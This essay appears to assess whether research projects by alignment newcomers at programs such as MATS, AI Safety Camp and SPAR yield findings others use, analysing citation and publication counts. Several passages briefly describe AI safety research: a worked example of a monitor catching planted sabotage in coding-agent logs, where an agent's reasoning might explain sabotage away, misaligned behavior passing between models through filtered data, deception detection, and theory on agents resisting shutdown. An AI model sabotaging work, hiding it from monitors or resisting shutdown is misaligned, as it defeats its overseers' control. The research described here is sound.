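# Do research projects done by alignment newcomers produce findings that others use?

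## What does a newcomer's alignment project look like, and when is it busywork?

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. It ranges from mathematics and philosophy to experiments on language models. It overlaps with work on AI security and government policy, and people in the field call all three "AI safety".

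Many people enter the field through a program, often called a "fellowship" or "camp", that gives a newcomer a project for some weeks or months. It usually also provides a mentor, a more experienced researcher who proposes or supervises the work. A newcomer here is someone doing a first or second research project in alignment, whatever their experience elsewhere, so a physicist with a doctorate and ten papers can be one. Most of these projects are *scoped projects*, meaning that somebody settles the question, the method and the end point before the work starts. Without this scoping, few beginners would finish anything in three months, but it also raises the suspicion that some projects exist only because a beginner can do them.

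### The programs

Five programs show the range, from a single weekend to half a year of full-time work.

- MATS (originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars) joins fellows to established researchers for one research project. The round described in MATS's *Summer 2026* ran from June through August with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and offered some fellows an extension of six months or more.
- AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is online and part-time, and people work in teams. AI Safety Camp listed 27 public projects for its eleventh edition, in early 2026.
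- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is also remote and part-time. For spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 three-month projects and did not require any earlier research experience.
- Apart Research runs hackathons, usually over a weekend, in which small teams write up a quick experiment as a short report for judges.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program belongs to the AI company of that name. Anthropic launched it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 full-time fellows, with the company's own researchers as mentors, and cut the length to four months for the 2026 cohorts.

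The usual figure for how many people pass through such programs in a year comes from an April 2026 post by Topaz, agucova and Bates, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, which estimated that there were over 20 research fellowships and projected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026. The projection combined public and private information about twenty named programs and extrapolated from actual data that stopped in late 2024.

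The figure is a poor count of alignment newcomers. Some of the twenty programs train people for policy work, and about 45 of SPAR's spring projects were on policy and governance. Some people are probably counted more than once. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the Cambridge fellowship ERA, lists a researcher who had already completed two other programs, including MATS. The figure also misses some newcomers, because the list of programs includes Apart's fellowship but not its hackathons, and it predates the pilot fellowship that OpenAI scheduled to start in September 2026. There are fewer projects than fellows because many newcomers work in teams. SPAR expected over 200 newcomers for about 80 projects in fall 2025. About a thousand projects a year seems a fair guess, though nobody has published a count.

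### From proposal to write-up

AI Safety Camp describes the whole path of a project in its calls for applicants, which makes it a good one to follow.

A newcomer's project starts when someone with an idea and some research experience applies to lead a team. The idea can be borrowed, but AI Safety Camp wants leads to understand it and why it matters, and to cite whoever had it first. The lead writes the proposal on a template, an organizer helps improve it, and the camp asks earlier leads and a few other trusted people for comments. The camp opens applications for team members only when the plan is ready. The lead reads the applications, picks the team and guides the work. Team members put in ten hours a week and come to a weekly meeting.

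Newcomers now join AI Safety Camp after the main choices have been made, but this was not always so. In a reply to Charlie Steiner (2022), *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, the camp's program coordinator recalled that participants at the first camp proposed their own topics and formed teams around them. At later editions, teams still chose their topics and could then approach someone from a list of willing mentors. From the sixth edition, the mentors picked the problems. Steiner, an independent alignment researcher who had interviewed participants and mentors, suspected that the change was a response to teams that had picked badly and run into trouble. Even then, the mentors' plans did not fully settle the work, since by the coordinator's account at least half of the teams in the 2022 online edition ended up exploring angles that the mentors had not planned.

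Other programs choose projects differently. At SPAR, mentors post projects and newcomers apply to them. MATS applicants apply to mentors. According to yeedrag's *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), they either propose a project in the application or settle on one with the mentor after acceptance. According to AI Safety Tracker, Anthropic fellows choose and shape their projects with the company's researchers. The policy fellowship described in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lets fellows choose their own projects.

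The middle stage is fairly similar across the technical projects. The newcomer reads a handful of papers, gets somebody else's code to run, reproduces a published result, changes one thing and measures the difference. Steiner put a camp project at about a hundred hours, while a full-time summer is perhaps five times that. He thought the time limit affected the kind of question as well as its size. A short project has to be easy, but most areas have easy questions. A *fixed* length is more restrictive because it favors work whose duration is predictable. That suits engineering and discourages conceptual research, where people may struggle for months before they know what the question is.

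How much mentors do varies. SPAR lets its mentors commit between two and ten hours a week, and it typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar. Someone who recently finished one program can therefore mentor in another. In the camp editions that Steiner asked about, most mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report, while the teams made the decisions.

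At the end there is something to read. Usually it takes one of these forms:

- A forum post, most often on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where alignment researchers publish informally. No referee has to approve it first.
- A workshop paper, which is a short paper for a side event of a conference, usually after lighter review than the main conference gives.
- A conference paper. In machine learning the big conferences do the job that journals do in other sciences, and their review takes months.

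A conference paper therefore tends to appear after the program is over, if the newcomer or the mentor keeps going, as many do. In Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, another fellowship, most fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and about 70% of recent fellows have continued on funded extensions. Over 80% of the first cohort at Anthropic produced papers. Some projects are not research, such as one in the 2026 edition of AI Safety Camp to create a YouTube channel for short videos.

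### What a project can yield

In one of the Anthropic projects, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. Anthropic reports that a "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both models had started from the same base model. Misaligned behavior passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the data had been filtered. This counts as a finding because people who have never met the researchers can learn something about AI models from it.

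A finding is one possible yield among several, and program organizers do not always put it first. Steiner drew up six jobs that a camp might be doing. It could educate relative newcomers and get them more interested in alignment research. It could offer something like a university class project, for people partway through their training. It could let people test their fit, that is, find out whether they want to do more of this work. It could bring together groups that last beyond the camp. It could help skilled people send employers and collaborators an honest signal of what they can do. And it could produce useful research. (His interviews led him to rank that last job below testing fit and signaling.)

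Leaving aside the lasting groups, a newcomer's project can provide a finding, training, a test of fit or a signal. It can provide any one of these without the others. A newcomer who discovers in week six that they dislike research has had a successful test of fit, whether or not the paper works out. Another may produce a table of measurements that a mentor badly needed but learn almost nothing.

These goals can also conflict. Steiner pointed out that closer supervision might improve the research but weaken the signal, because an employer can no longer tell whose judgment the paper reflects. Closer supervision also might not increase the total amount of useful research, if the mentor would have done more alone on another topic. SPAR's pitch combines even more goals: newcomers gain skills, mentors get help with their own projects and practice in managing research, and both come away with work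 to show.

Only the finding reaches people outside the project, and the test is whether anyone *builds on* it. Later researchers build on a finding when their own work depends on its method, data, tool or result. A finding that is merely cited in a list of twenty references often hasn't been used in any of these ways.

### Two tests for busywork

A newcomer's project is busywork if no possible result would change what anyone does next, and if it teaches the newcomer little that a better project wouldn't have taught. A project that meets only one of these conditions is not busywork.

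Suppose a research group uses a small language model to read the logs of an AI coding agent and flag anything that looks like sabotage. The group hasn't decided whether to show this monitor only the agent's actions or also the reasoning the agent wrote down beforehand. A newcomer takes 500 logs, half of them containing sabotage that the group planted, and runs the monitor both ways, each time set to wrongly flag one in twenty clean logs. The group will keep the reasoning if it helps the monitor catch more sabotage. It will remove the reasoning if the monitor catches less, perhaps because the agent explains the sabotage away, or if there is no difference, since shorter logs take less compute to check. The group's next step depends on the result, and the newcomer has learned to run a controlled comparison.

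Suppose another newcomer puts a public set of 200 harmful requests to three old chat models that nobody deploys any more, and reports which model refused most often. This is busywork. Nobody is choosing between the models and no theory predicts their order, so no ranking would surprise or help anyone. The newcomer learns to send requests to a model and draw a bar chart, which they would have learned in the first week of the monitor project.

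A small change would keep this project from being busywork. Suppose the people who maintain the set of requests suspect that the scores depend more on wording than on harm, and will withdraw the set if that is true. The newcomer could then rewrite each request in several ways and run the same three old models. The work would be as dull as before and only slightly harder, but the maintainers would use the result to decide whether to keep the set.

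Projects that fail only one of the tests are not busywork. Reproducing a famous, undisputed experiment won't change anyone's plans, but it can be excellent training, and it is a problem only if it is presented as a contribution. Cleaning a dataset for a mentor may teach the newcomer very little but still save the mentor a month of work.

The outcome of the first test depends on how strictly it is read. If any future reader who might care counts, every project passes, but if only existing users count, exploratory work that has no users yet fails. The test becomes workable if the mentor writes down, before the project starts, who would act differently and under which two results. For conceptual work, that person may well be the mentor, deciding whether to drop a line of thought. This still relies on the word of someone who proposed the project and wants help with it. The weak point of the second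 test is the "better project", which has to be one the newcomer could have done with the mentors and hours available. Otherwise, every project fails by comparison with an ideal one.

Both tests apply to the project as it stood at the start, because a good bet that failed can look just like busywork afterwards. Suppose the monitor group has an idea for a new training method, gives it a one in five chance of working, and hands it to a newcomer, who cannot make it work. Nobody uses the result, but the group would have adopted the method if it had worked, and at those odds four in five such projects should fail.

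If the newcomer with the 500 logs finds no difference, that null result still answers the question, provided the experiment could have detected a difference. With 250 sabotaged logs, it would almost always detect a gap of twenty percentage points in the catch rate, but it could easily miss a gap of three. The newcomer can therefore report that there is no *large* difference, and the group can act on that. The same report based on ten logs would be worthless, but because of poor execution rather than a poor question.

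Counting every unused result as busywork overstates the amount of busywork, because the count includes reasonable projects that failed and uncited null results that stopped somebody from wasting a month. Citation counts can also hide busywork, since a pointless paper on a fashionable topic may be cited fairly often by people who just need a reference.

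## How much of the work done at MATS gets cited?

Most MATS papers get cited, but some far more than others. MATS lists 45 papers from three of its older cohorts. The typical one has about 50 citations, while the top five account for half of the total. Some projects never produce anything that others could cite. About three in ten fellows from the two 2024 cohorts had no publication on record by May 2026.

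These figures are probably close to the best that newcomers' projects can do. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 got offers (MATS, 2026), so participants are already a strong group when they start, and many work with mentors from the leading AI companies. MATS also publishes the fullest counts of any program, which makes it a good place to begin.

### The totals

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, which closed in January, MATS reported running totals of 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. In another version of the call, MATS gave 7,800 citations and linked the number to a Google Scholar profile, so the count comes from Google's free index of academic writing.

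The totals then rose quickly. In May 2026 MATS reported more than 200 publications and over 12,300 citations. Dhan (2026), a MATS staff member, repeated both numbers in *Apply by Jun. 7*, a June message to a mathematics mailing list. By August MATS had 631 alumni, more than 215 publications and over 17,000 citations. Its home page lists the same publication and citation totals and an h-index of 59.

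Citations more than doubled between January and August, while the number of papers grew by less than half. Most of the rise must come from papers that MATS fellows had written earlier, because even if the 65 added papers had 30 citations each, they would supply only a fifth of the 9,600 added citations. Some of the rise may also come from adding overlooked old papers to the profile, which brings in all of their past citations at once.

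Most MATS papers have fewer citations than the mean, which was about 49 per paper in January and 79 in August. The January h-index of 37 means that 37 papers had at least 37 citations each and the other 113 of the 150 had at most 37, so at least three quarters were below the mean. In August the h-index was 59, so 156 of the 215 papers had at most 59 citations each, and at least 72% were below the mean.

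The same arithmetic sets a minimum for how concentrated the citations are. In the January figures, the 113 less-cited papers have at most 37 citations each, or 4,181 in total. That leaves at least 3,219 for the top 37 papers, so about a quarter of the papers received at least 43% of the citations.

### Paper by paper

MATS also publishes citation counts for individual papers, which show how far the actual concentration of citations exceeds the lower bound. Its *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2023* and *Winter 2024* pages list 45 papers in total, with counts that MATS apparently updated between March and August 2026.

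| Cohort | Fellows with a listed paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Most-cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 15 of 58 | 8 | 266 | 319 | 757 |
| Summer 2023 | 26 of 60 | 18 | 56 | 214 | 1,062 |
| Winter 2024 | 32 of 63 | 19 | 20 | 65 | 449 |
| All three | – | 45 | 52 | 170 | 1,062 |

Of the 45 papers, 33 have fewer citations than the mean of 170, and the five most-cited papers account for 51% of the total. Eight papers have between one and nine citations, although the program that produced them ended at least two years before the count.

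The lists are probably incomplete in a way that inflates the medians. Winter 2023 has only eight papers for 58 fellows, and its median is almost five times the next cohort's. Those papers had an extra half year to gather citations, but that can't explain such a large gap. It seems more likely that MATS listed the papers people remembered. The Winter 2024 list covers about half of the fellows, so its median of 20 is a better guess at what a typical paper gets in two years.

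A newer cohort shows the same pattern. Thirty papers from Summer 2024 had a median of 17.5 citations and a mean of 37, according to counts MATS published in December 2025. Three had no citations yet, and one had more than a third of the total.

### How many fellows publish at all

Citation counts leave out every project that didn't produce a paper. The best evidence on those projects comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one of 31 analyses generated on May 10, 2026, to help plan selection for the autumn cohort. The set is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own site, but it uses application files and mentors' evaluations that an outsider would be unlikely to have.

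The analysis counts a fellow as published if an existing tracker of alumni publications lists at least one of their publications. Cohort numbers ending in ".0" refer to the main program, and those ending in ".1" refer to the extension that some fellows go on to. People who did both appear only under the extension.

| Cohort | People | Share with a publication | Median papers | Mean citations per person |
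|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (winter 2024) | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 (extension) | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 (extension) | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 (winter 2025) | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 (extension) | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 (extension) | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

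With each main program and its extension combined, mean citations per person (the last column) fall from 44 for the oldest cohort to 35, 16, 7 and finally 2 for the newest. This doesn't show that MATS is getting worse, because newer cohorts have had less time to be cited. According to the analysis, fellows in cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish, and those in 9.0 about six months. A paper has to be written and often reviewed, and then other people have to read it, do their own work and publish that, so a citation count taken after six months mostly reflects how little time has passed.

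The share of people with a publication levels off sooner. Counting the main program and extension together again, it is 65% for the winter 2024 round, 76% for summer 2024, 77% for winter 2025, 59% for summer 2025 and 14% for the round after that. Most fellows who publish seem to do so within about a year and a half. Across the two 2024 rounds, 90 of 126 people (71%) had a publication.

The extension rows always look better than the main-program rows, most strikingly in summer 2024, with 94% against 62%. The extension itself can't explain all of this difference. Fellows have to apply for it, and MATS chooses the ones who have shown promise, so the ".0" rows contain the people who didn't apply or didn't get in, as well as those who left for a job. The extension also gives people 6 to 12 more months of funding to finish a paper. The table can't separate these causes.

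MATS reported that by December 2024, 75% of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension had published their results in some form, whether as a paper, a forum post or code. Conferences had accepted work from 57% of those people, or roughly 15 of the 36.

The cohort table is best treated as approximate. Its rows add up to 382 people, while the tracker has 584 entries. Some people may have one entry for the main program and another for the extension, and some entries may belong to fellows whom nobody could match to an application. If unpublished fellows were harder to match, the shares are too high. Two tables in the analysis also disagree on whether 12 or 13 people in cohort 9.0 had published. The outcome is *post-program* publications, which may include papers that alumni wrote in later jobs.

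Double counting is a bigger problem for the citation column. When three fellows write a paper together, a tracker organized by person can credit each of them with all its citations. The 19 papers on the Winter 2024 page have 1,238 citations, but adding up the citations of each named fellow gives 2,419, almost twice as many. The two rows for that round in the cohort table add up to about 2,230, close enough to the inflated figure to suggest that the table also double counts. Multiplying the means by the number of people therefore doesn't give a reliable citation total for MATS.

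Some of the publishing would presumably have happened without MATS, because some fellows were already publishing researchers when they arrived. The analysis also tested whether information from fellows' applications could predict who would publish. For a randomly chosen pair of fellows, one who published and one who didn't, the prediction ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% by chance. The real accuracy is lower, because the samples were small and the prediction was tested on the same people it was fitted to. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest single predictor was a score for the applicant's earlier publication record.

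### What alumni said in 2024

Before these counts, the main evidence was a survey of people from the first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%.

The people who didn't reply could change the result a great deal. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 49 said they had published. If none of the 85 who didn't reply had published anything, the true share would be 31%. If all of them had, it would be 85%. The real number is surely between the two, and the later cohort table suggests that 68% was close, though that table seems to leave out much of the informal writing that the survey included.

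In the survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That is larger than the share of respondents who had published anything, so it presumably covers only those with a publication. It also combines two very different answers, since someone who thinks there was a one in five chance of never writing the paper can honestly tick "possibly". Other respondents reported a smaller effect: 10% said that MATS brought the publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made the publication much better.

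All of this relies on people's own judgment of what they would otherwise have done, and there is no comparison group to check it against. MATS got 123 replies to a 2025 survey, again from volunteers and probably from the more successful alumni. MATS has also been working on an updated impact analysis.

One respondent in 2024 had about ten project ideas and planned to start with those that connected to other people's work. The respondent did not want to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion". That risk is real, and citation counts may not show when a LessWrong post has been forgotten.

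### What a citation count misses

Authors add many citations only as a courtesy, to acknowledge related work or satisfy a reviewer. MATS's published figures don't separate these from citations that reflect real use. As a purely hypothetical example, if one citation in ten came from work that depends on the cited paper, the median paper among the 45 would have about five real users, the median paper from Winter 2024 would have two, and the papers with two citations would most likely have none. The real rate must also vary a lot by type of paper. People usually cite a benchmark because they ran it, or at least considered running it, whereas they may cite a survey article just to fill out an introduction.

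Self-citation has little effect on large citation totals, but it can account for all of a rarely cited paper's citations. A fellow who cites their first paper in a follow-up may be building on its findings, but the citation doesn't show that *others* found them useful. The MATS total also includes citations from one MATS paper to another. If each of the 215 papers cited ten others from the program, which is a generous assumption, that would produce 2,150 citations, or about an eighth of the 17,000. Later papers by mentors and alumni outside the program would add more, but most of the total must still come from other people. However, each of the four papers with two citations could have received both from follow-ups, one by the fellow and one by the mentor.

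Then there is the question of whose work the citations reward. MATS names its own fellows separately from the full list of authors, so it is possible to check. The five papers that hold half of the citations have 58 places in their author lists, and fellows from the cohort in question fill 11 of them. One paper with 390 citations has 57 authors, and MATS credits one of them as a fellow, though at least one other was in the same cohort. If one splits every paper's citations equally among its authors, the credited fellows get about 2,260 of the 7,649 citations on the 45 papers, or 30%. (The credits leave out a few co-authors who were also fellows, some of them in other rounds, so the true share is slightly higher.)

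An equal split probably gives the fellows too little credit, though. A fellow is the first author on 32 of the 45 papers, and in machine learning the first author is usually whoever did most of the work. These 32 papers received 57% of the citations. So a good part of the credit belongs to newcomers, but some of the most cited papers are big collaborations that would probably have gone ahead without any particular fellow.

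The mentor's reputation also affects citation counts, and no way of splitting the citations can remove that effect. A paper with a famous last author gets more readers than the same paper from an unknown team, and some of those readers will cite it. Measuring the effect would require similar papers with and without the famous name. The MATS counts show how newcomers do with unusually prominent mentors, and a newcomer in a program with less prominent mentors shouldn't expect the same.

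Citation counts also depend on a field's size and speed. Seven of the 45 papers consist mainly of theorems or formal arguments, on topics such as when an artificial agent would resist shutdown. Their median is 9 citations, and none has more than 22. The other 38 papers, nearly all of them experiments on neural networks, have a median of 83. The theory may be less useful, but far fewer people write theoretical alignment papers that could cite it, and each of those papers takes longer to write. A method for steering language models also interests many people who aren't particularly concerned with alignment. The gap in citations would exist even if the two kinds of work were equally good, so comparing a theory project with a language-model project by citations is close to meaningless.

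Finally, people use some work without citing it. Programmers can run a fellow's code without writing a paper. Many MATS mentors work at AI companies, where a team can adopt a fellow's method in an internal tool or drop a plan because a fellow's experiment failed. Companies have little reason to write up such decisions and some reason to keep them private. The research group could decide what to do next based on the newcomer's test of the sabotage monitor, even if no paper cites it.

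## What do the programs with easier entry produce?

AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Apart Research admit many people who would have little chance of getting into MATS, and they mostly get fewer papers from these participants. Four months after the tenth AI Safety Camp ended, four of its 27 projects had produced a paper. Apart Research has reported about one peer-reviewed publication for every 22 hackathon reports. SPAR may be an exception. It says most of its projects lead to papers, but that claim is hard to check.

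These rates aren't directly comparable with the 71% of MATS fellows from the two 2024 rounds who had a publication. The MATS figure is a share of people, not projects, so a team of five with one paper would count as five published fellows at MATS but only one successful project at the camp. The MATS fellows had also had about two years to publish.

### The 2024 argument over AI Safety Camp

In January 2024, AI Safety Camp was running its ninth edition without funds. Its two organizers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, announced that there would be no tenth unless donors funded it. The appeal brought in some donations and started an argument about whether the camp produced enough to deserve them.

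One commenter thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down, and tried to work out what it was. The camp's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund listed papers from its projects, but only two dated from 2022 or later. One was in what the commenter called a second-tier journal, and the other was at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The latest camp had 52 participants, so the commenter thought this looked like a poor rate of publication, especially since two cohorts had had time to publish.

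An alumnus replied that the list had only eight papers since the first camp in 2018. Six came from the first four years and two from the next two, a drop from 1.5 a year to 1 that could easily be chance. If the early camps were good, as the critic had heard from colleagues, they were good without producing many papers. Counting 52 participants also makes the rate look worse than it was, because that edition of AI Safety Camp had only fourteen teams.

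The organizers defended the camp differently. Ellen pointed to an overview of about 50 outputs, most of them forum posts, and said that the camp had never pushed teams to publish in selective venues. Linsefors argued that most of the value was in training, and that alumni had many later publications that weren't on the list. The critic had suggested counting what recent alumni went on to produce, but didn't have time to do it. Linsefors agreed that this was a reasonable idea but a lot of work. She was also unsure how far the most successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp, which would make any such count hard to interpret.

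The strongest evidence for the camp came from a donor who had attended in 2022 and then moved to Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. The project this person began at the camp was "basically still continuing" at Apollo, and four of the six people on their interpretability team (which studies the inner workings of models) had also attended the camp at some point. But this person was continuing their own project, and we can't tell from this whether anyone unconnected with the camp used it.

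In the LessWrong discussion under AI Safety Camp's appeal, the critic also examined a forum report from the eighth camp on soft optimization, which means limiting how hard an AI system pursues an imperfect goal. The critic compared it with a post of their own that had taken nine person-weeks and that they considered not quite good enough to publish. The team's report seemed slightly weaker, and the critic estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15, because the team had worked only about ten hours a week. This seems right, since four people working ten hours a week for twelve weeks comes to 480 hours, or twelve full-time weeks. The beginners therefore spent between a third and two thirds more time than the critic, much of it learning the subject. That is a decent result, but the report is one of about fifty posts, the critic chose it because it cited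 their own work, and nobody in the discussion graded the rest.

Oliver Habryka's objection was mainly about the camp's project leads and their research directions, not its papers. Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, and looked directly at the people who would lead projects in an upcoming edition, probably the 2023 one. Almost none of the leads or their research directions seemed exciting to Habryka, who considered funding only the good teams but found too few and recommended against a grant. The fund's grants to earlier camps still seemed good to Habryka, who thought the leads had since become markedly worse, making the earlier track record weak evidence about the new camps.

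This is a reasonable way to judge a program that has changed its structure, but it depends entirely on one person's taste in research. The alumnus at Apollo looked briefly at the ninth camp's projects and thought they were no worse on average than those of 2022, when established mentors had proposed the topics. Neither the alumnus nor Habryka tried to measure the difference. When the camp appealed for money again, Habryka's main reason for not helping was doubt about one of the organizers, which is even weaker evidence about the projects.

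Some of the doubters softened their criticism. The critic edited the comment to point readers to Linsefors's reply about training. Another reader found the criticism helpful at first, but then decided that a lack of papers was unsurprising in a program for people at an earlier stage. A former participant thought the camp's projects were worse than MATS's but guessed that the camp was about fifty times cheaper. Donors gave enough to run the camp again.

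### Checking the longer list

AI Safety Camp keeps a running list of outputs. For the first eight camps, the list has 62 entries, which the organizers label as 45 blog posts, eight pieces of software and nine papers. One of the nine papers is only a draft.

At least four of the eight finished papers came out in 2022 or 2023, while the critic counted two. One of them, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared at ICML, a conference of about the same standing as NeurIPS, but its team came from the fifth camp, so it isn't much evidence in favor of the later camps. The sixth, seventh and eighth camps have three finished papers between them on the list: a workshop paper, a journal article and a preprint (a paper posted online without peer review).

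In the LessWrong discussion, Ellen had suggested that it would be concerning if the number of papers, weighted in some way, had fallen relative to earlier editions. The unweighted number per camp didn't fall, since the list has five papers from the first five camps and three from the next three. The number did fall if papers at prestigious venues get extra weight, because the two papers at top conferences came from the first and fifth camps. There are so few papers that a single acceptance could change either result.

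The critic probably judged the 2023 cohort (the eighth camp) too early. A team at the first camp started a paper in early 2018, released it in December 2020 and got it into NeurIPS in 2021. At that pace, a good project from the 2023 cohort would have reached a conference in 2026.

The list overstates the camp's contribution in some places and is incomplete in others. The organizers note that only about a quarter of the work on one post happened at the camp, and that the lead researcher on a series about goal-directedness would probably have written about as much without it. An alumnus who commented on AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* couldn't find in the organizers' records a grant for the project they had started at the camp, and suspected that other things were missing too.

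The ninth camp was much larger, with 26 projects. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that it had 159 participants, the most of any edition, and two staff, the fewest. Sixteen of its projects appear on the list of outputs. Excluding a duplicate and a draft, the list has four papers from the ninth camp, produced by only two teams. Five projects have only a placeholder, such as a note that the team is still drafting or intends to publish. Some of those teams may have finished later without anyone updating the list, but they may also have stopped when their members went back to their day jobs.

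### The tenth camp, project by project

AI Safety Camp (2025) published a more complete record of the next edition, which ran from January to April 2025. The post covers all 27 projects and links to any output each team had by early September. The table sorts the projects by the main output each one listed.

| Main output | Projects |
|---|---|
| Paper | 4 |
| Forum post, report or working notes | 7 |
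| Code or software tool | 4 |
| Campaign or policy work on pausing AI | 3 |
| Only a poster, slides or talks | 5 |
| Other (a website, a course sign-up form, links without a description) | 4 |

The sorting is rough, because many teams listed several things and some links have uninformative names. Lightning talks don't count for much here, since 25 of the 27 project teams gave one at the end of the camp.

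One of the four papers found that larger language models update their beliefs more consistently with probability theory when they see new evidence. Another found that punctuation plays a surprisingly large role inside GPT-2, an old language model, and a smaller role or none in two others. The third surveys methods for detecting and editing concepts inside language models. It came from a project called "Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World", so the team seems to have changed direction. The fourth is mostly the work of an established researcher, Abram Demski, who gave weekly lectures about a research agenda while the newcomers helped revise the paper. Two of the newcomers became co-authors.

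A team's most useful output is sometimes something other than a paper. One group studied the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that automates parts of research, and wrote a template that lets it run experiments on steering language models. The template is now in Sakana's official code repository, so somebody outside the camp judged it worth including. Most workshop papers don't have that much evidence of outside interest, although it doesn't prove that anyone has run the template.

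Other projects produced results that hardly anyone can use. One team compared methods of soft optimization and reported that its versions of an underexplored method called quantilization beat the standard approach in both test settings. The result is interesting for others working on the problem and follows naturally from the report that the critic examined in 2024. But the team listed only a lightning talk, without code or a written report, so anyone who wanted to build on the result would have to write to the team or repeat the work. A project on brain recordings and language models also listed only a talk, but the lack of a written report matters less there because the team found small correlations that it said needed more experiments.

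Several of the forum posts are progress reports. The biggest team, with 23 people, studied how a neural network works out the equation behind a series of numbers, and published an "intermediate report" and two interactive tools for exploring the network. Another team described where it got stuck and which of its experiments were inconclusive, which may save others from repeating the work. A third team tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. It submitted its work to a workshop about six weeks after the camp started, and found that simple detectors did about as well as asking a language model to judge. Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion in a paper at about the same time.

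A project without a paper is not necessarily a failure. The StopAI team, the only one that listed no outputs, spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco and making short videos, as its project intended. Judging whether that did any good would take a different kind of study. But leaving out all four projects in the camp's category for stopping or pausing AI, one of which planned a course on AI liability, raises the share with a paper only from 15% to 17%.

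Around fifteen of the camp's 27 projects left a paper, a written account or code that a stranger could read or run. Far fewer left a paper, and a sizable minority of the research projects left only a recorded talk or slides.

### SPAR's claim about papers

SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with newcomers among the authors. ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some of this work. SPAR's site shows only a selection of the work, so readers can't use it to check whether "most" is accurate.

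The claim implies a lot of papers. SPAR's demo day in December 2025 had more than 90 projects from one three-month round. If most of them led to papers, that round produced at least 46, and the spring 2026 round, with over 130 projects, would add at least 66. Together, the two rounds would have produced more than half as many papers as MATS has reported in its whole history.

That is possible, and counting preprints makes it easier, since a team can post one within days of finishing a decent write-up. Many of SPAR's mentors also know how to turn a modest result into a paper, and many pairs keep working after the three months end.

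Other details make the claim harder to believe. Newcomers can commit as little as five hours a week, or about 65 hours over the round, and many have no research experience. The 45 or so policy projects in spring 2026 may have led to briefs or reports for officials instead of papers. If none of those counted as papers, about 78% of the remaining projects would need to produce one for the claim to hold. In MATS's best round, 77% of fellows published, but they worked full-time, faced much tougher selection and had more than a year to publish.

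So the claim is plausible if a preprint means any finished paper posted online, but would be surprising if it meant peer-reviewed work. Anyone could test this by taking the projects from one demo day, waiting a year, and searching for each title and its authors. The search would take a few days, and SPAR could do it faster by asking its mentors.

### A thousand hours of theory

Dovetail is a small research group in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. Its organizer ran a three-month fellowship over the winter of 2024–25 with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Three of the four fellows were chosen from 14 applicants, and the fourth came from an AI Safety Camp project that the organizer had led. The fellows earned $25 an hour and had worked about 1,000 hours in total by mid-February.

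The fellows wrote eight main posts in that time. Four explained existing ideas, two gave opinions, and two contained original results, which the organizer described as small. They wrote no papers, and the organizer's main explanation was that they didn't have any results yet to put in one.

The fellows spent most of the three months getting up to speed, as participants had in the organizer's earlier camp project. This fits Steiner's point that a fixed program length discourages conceptual research. The organizer thought that three months of experiments often lead to a coherent paper, whatever the result, but that agent foundations takes longer. The organizer also took some of the blame, since other people had managed similar research in that time. Each of the four fellows had a separate project, which limited how much they could help each other and made it hard for the organizer to follow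 all the work. Encouraging the fellows to write explainers also left less time for new results.

Someone with the right skills might have been able to turn the material into papers anyway, but the organizer thought they would mostly waste readers' time and that it was more considerate not to write them. This is a good argument against judging programs by their paper counts, because a program under pressure to publish would have produced those papers. But the organizer also thought that aiming for papers might have led to more actual results. A deadline could have helped by forcing people to decide what they were claiming.

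The organizer extended the fellowship by four months and was more hopeful of results now that the fellows knew the subject. If three months is only enough to get started, a three-month program in this field is a training course, and it makes little sense to expect findings from it.

### From hackathon to paper

Apart Research is at the other extreme, with projects that last a weekend. Apart Research (2025) reported that more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons had submitted 485 research reports by November 2025. It also reported 22 peer-reviewed publications by its 105 fellows, whom Apart supports for longer after a hackathon.

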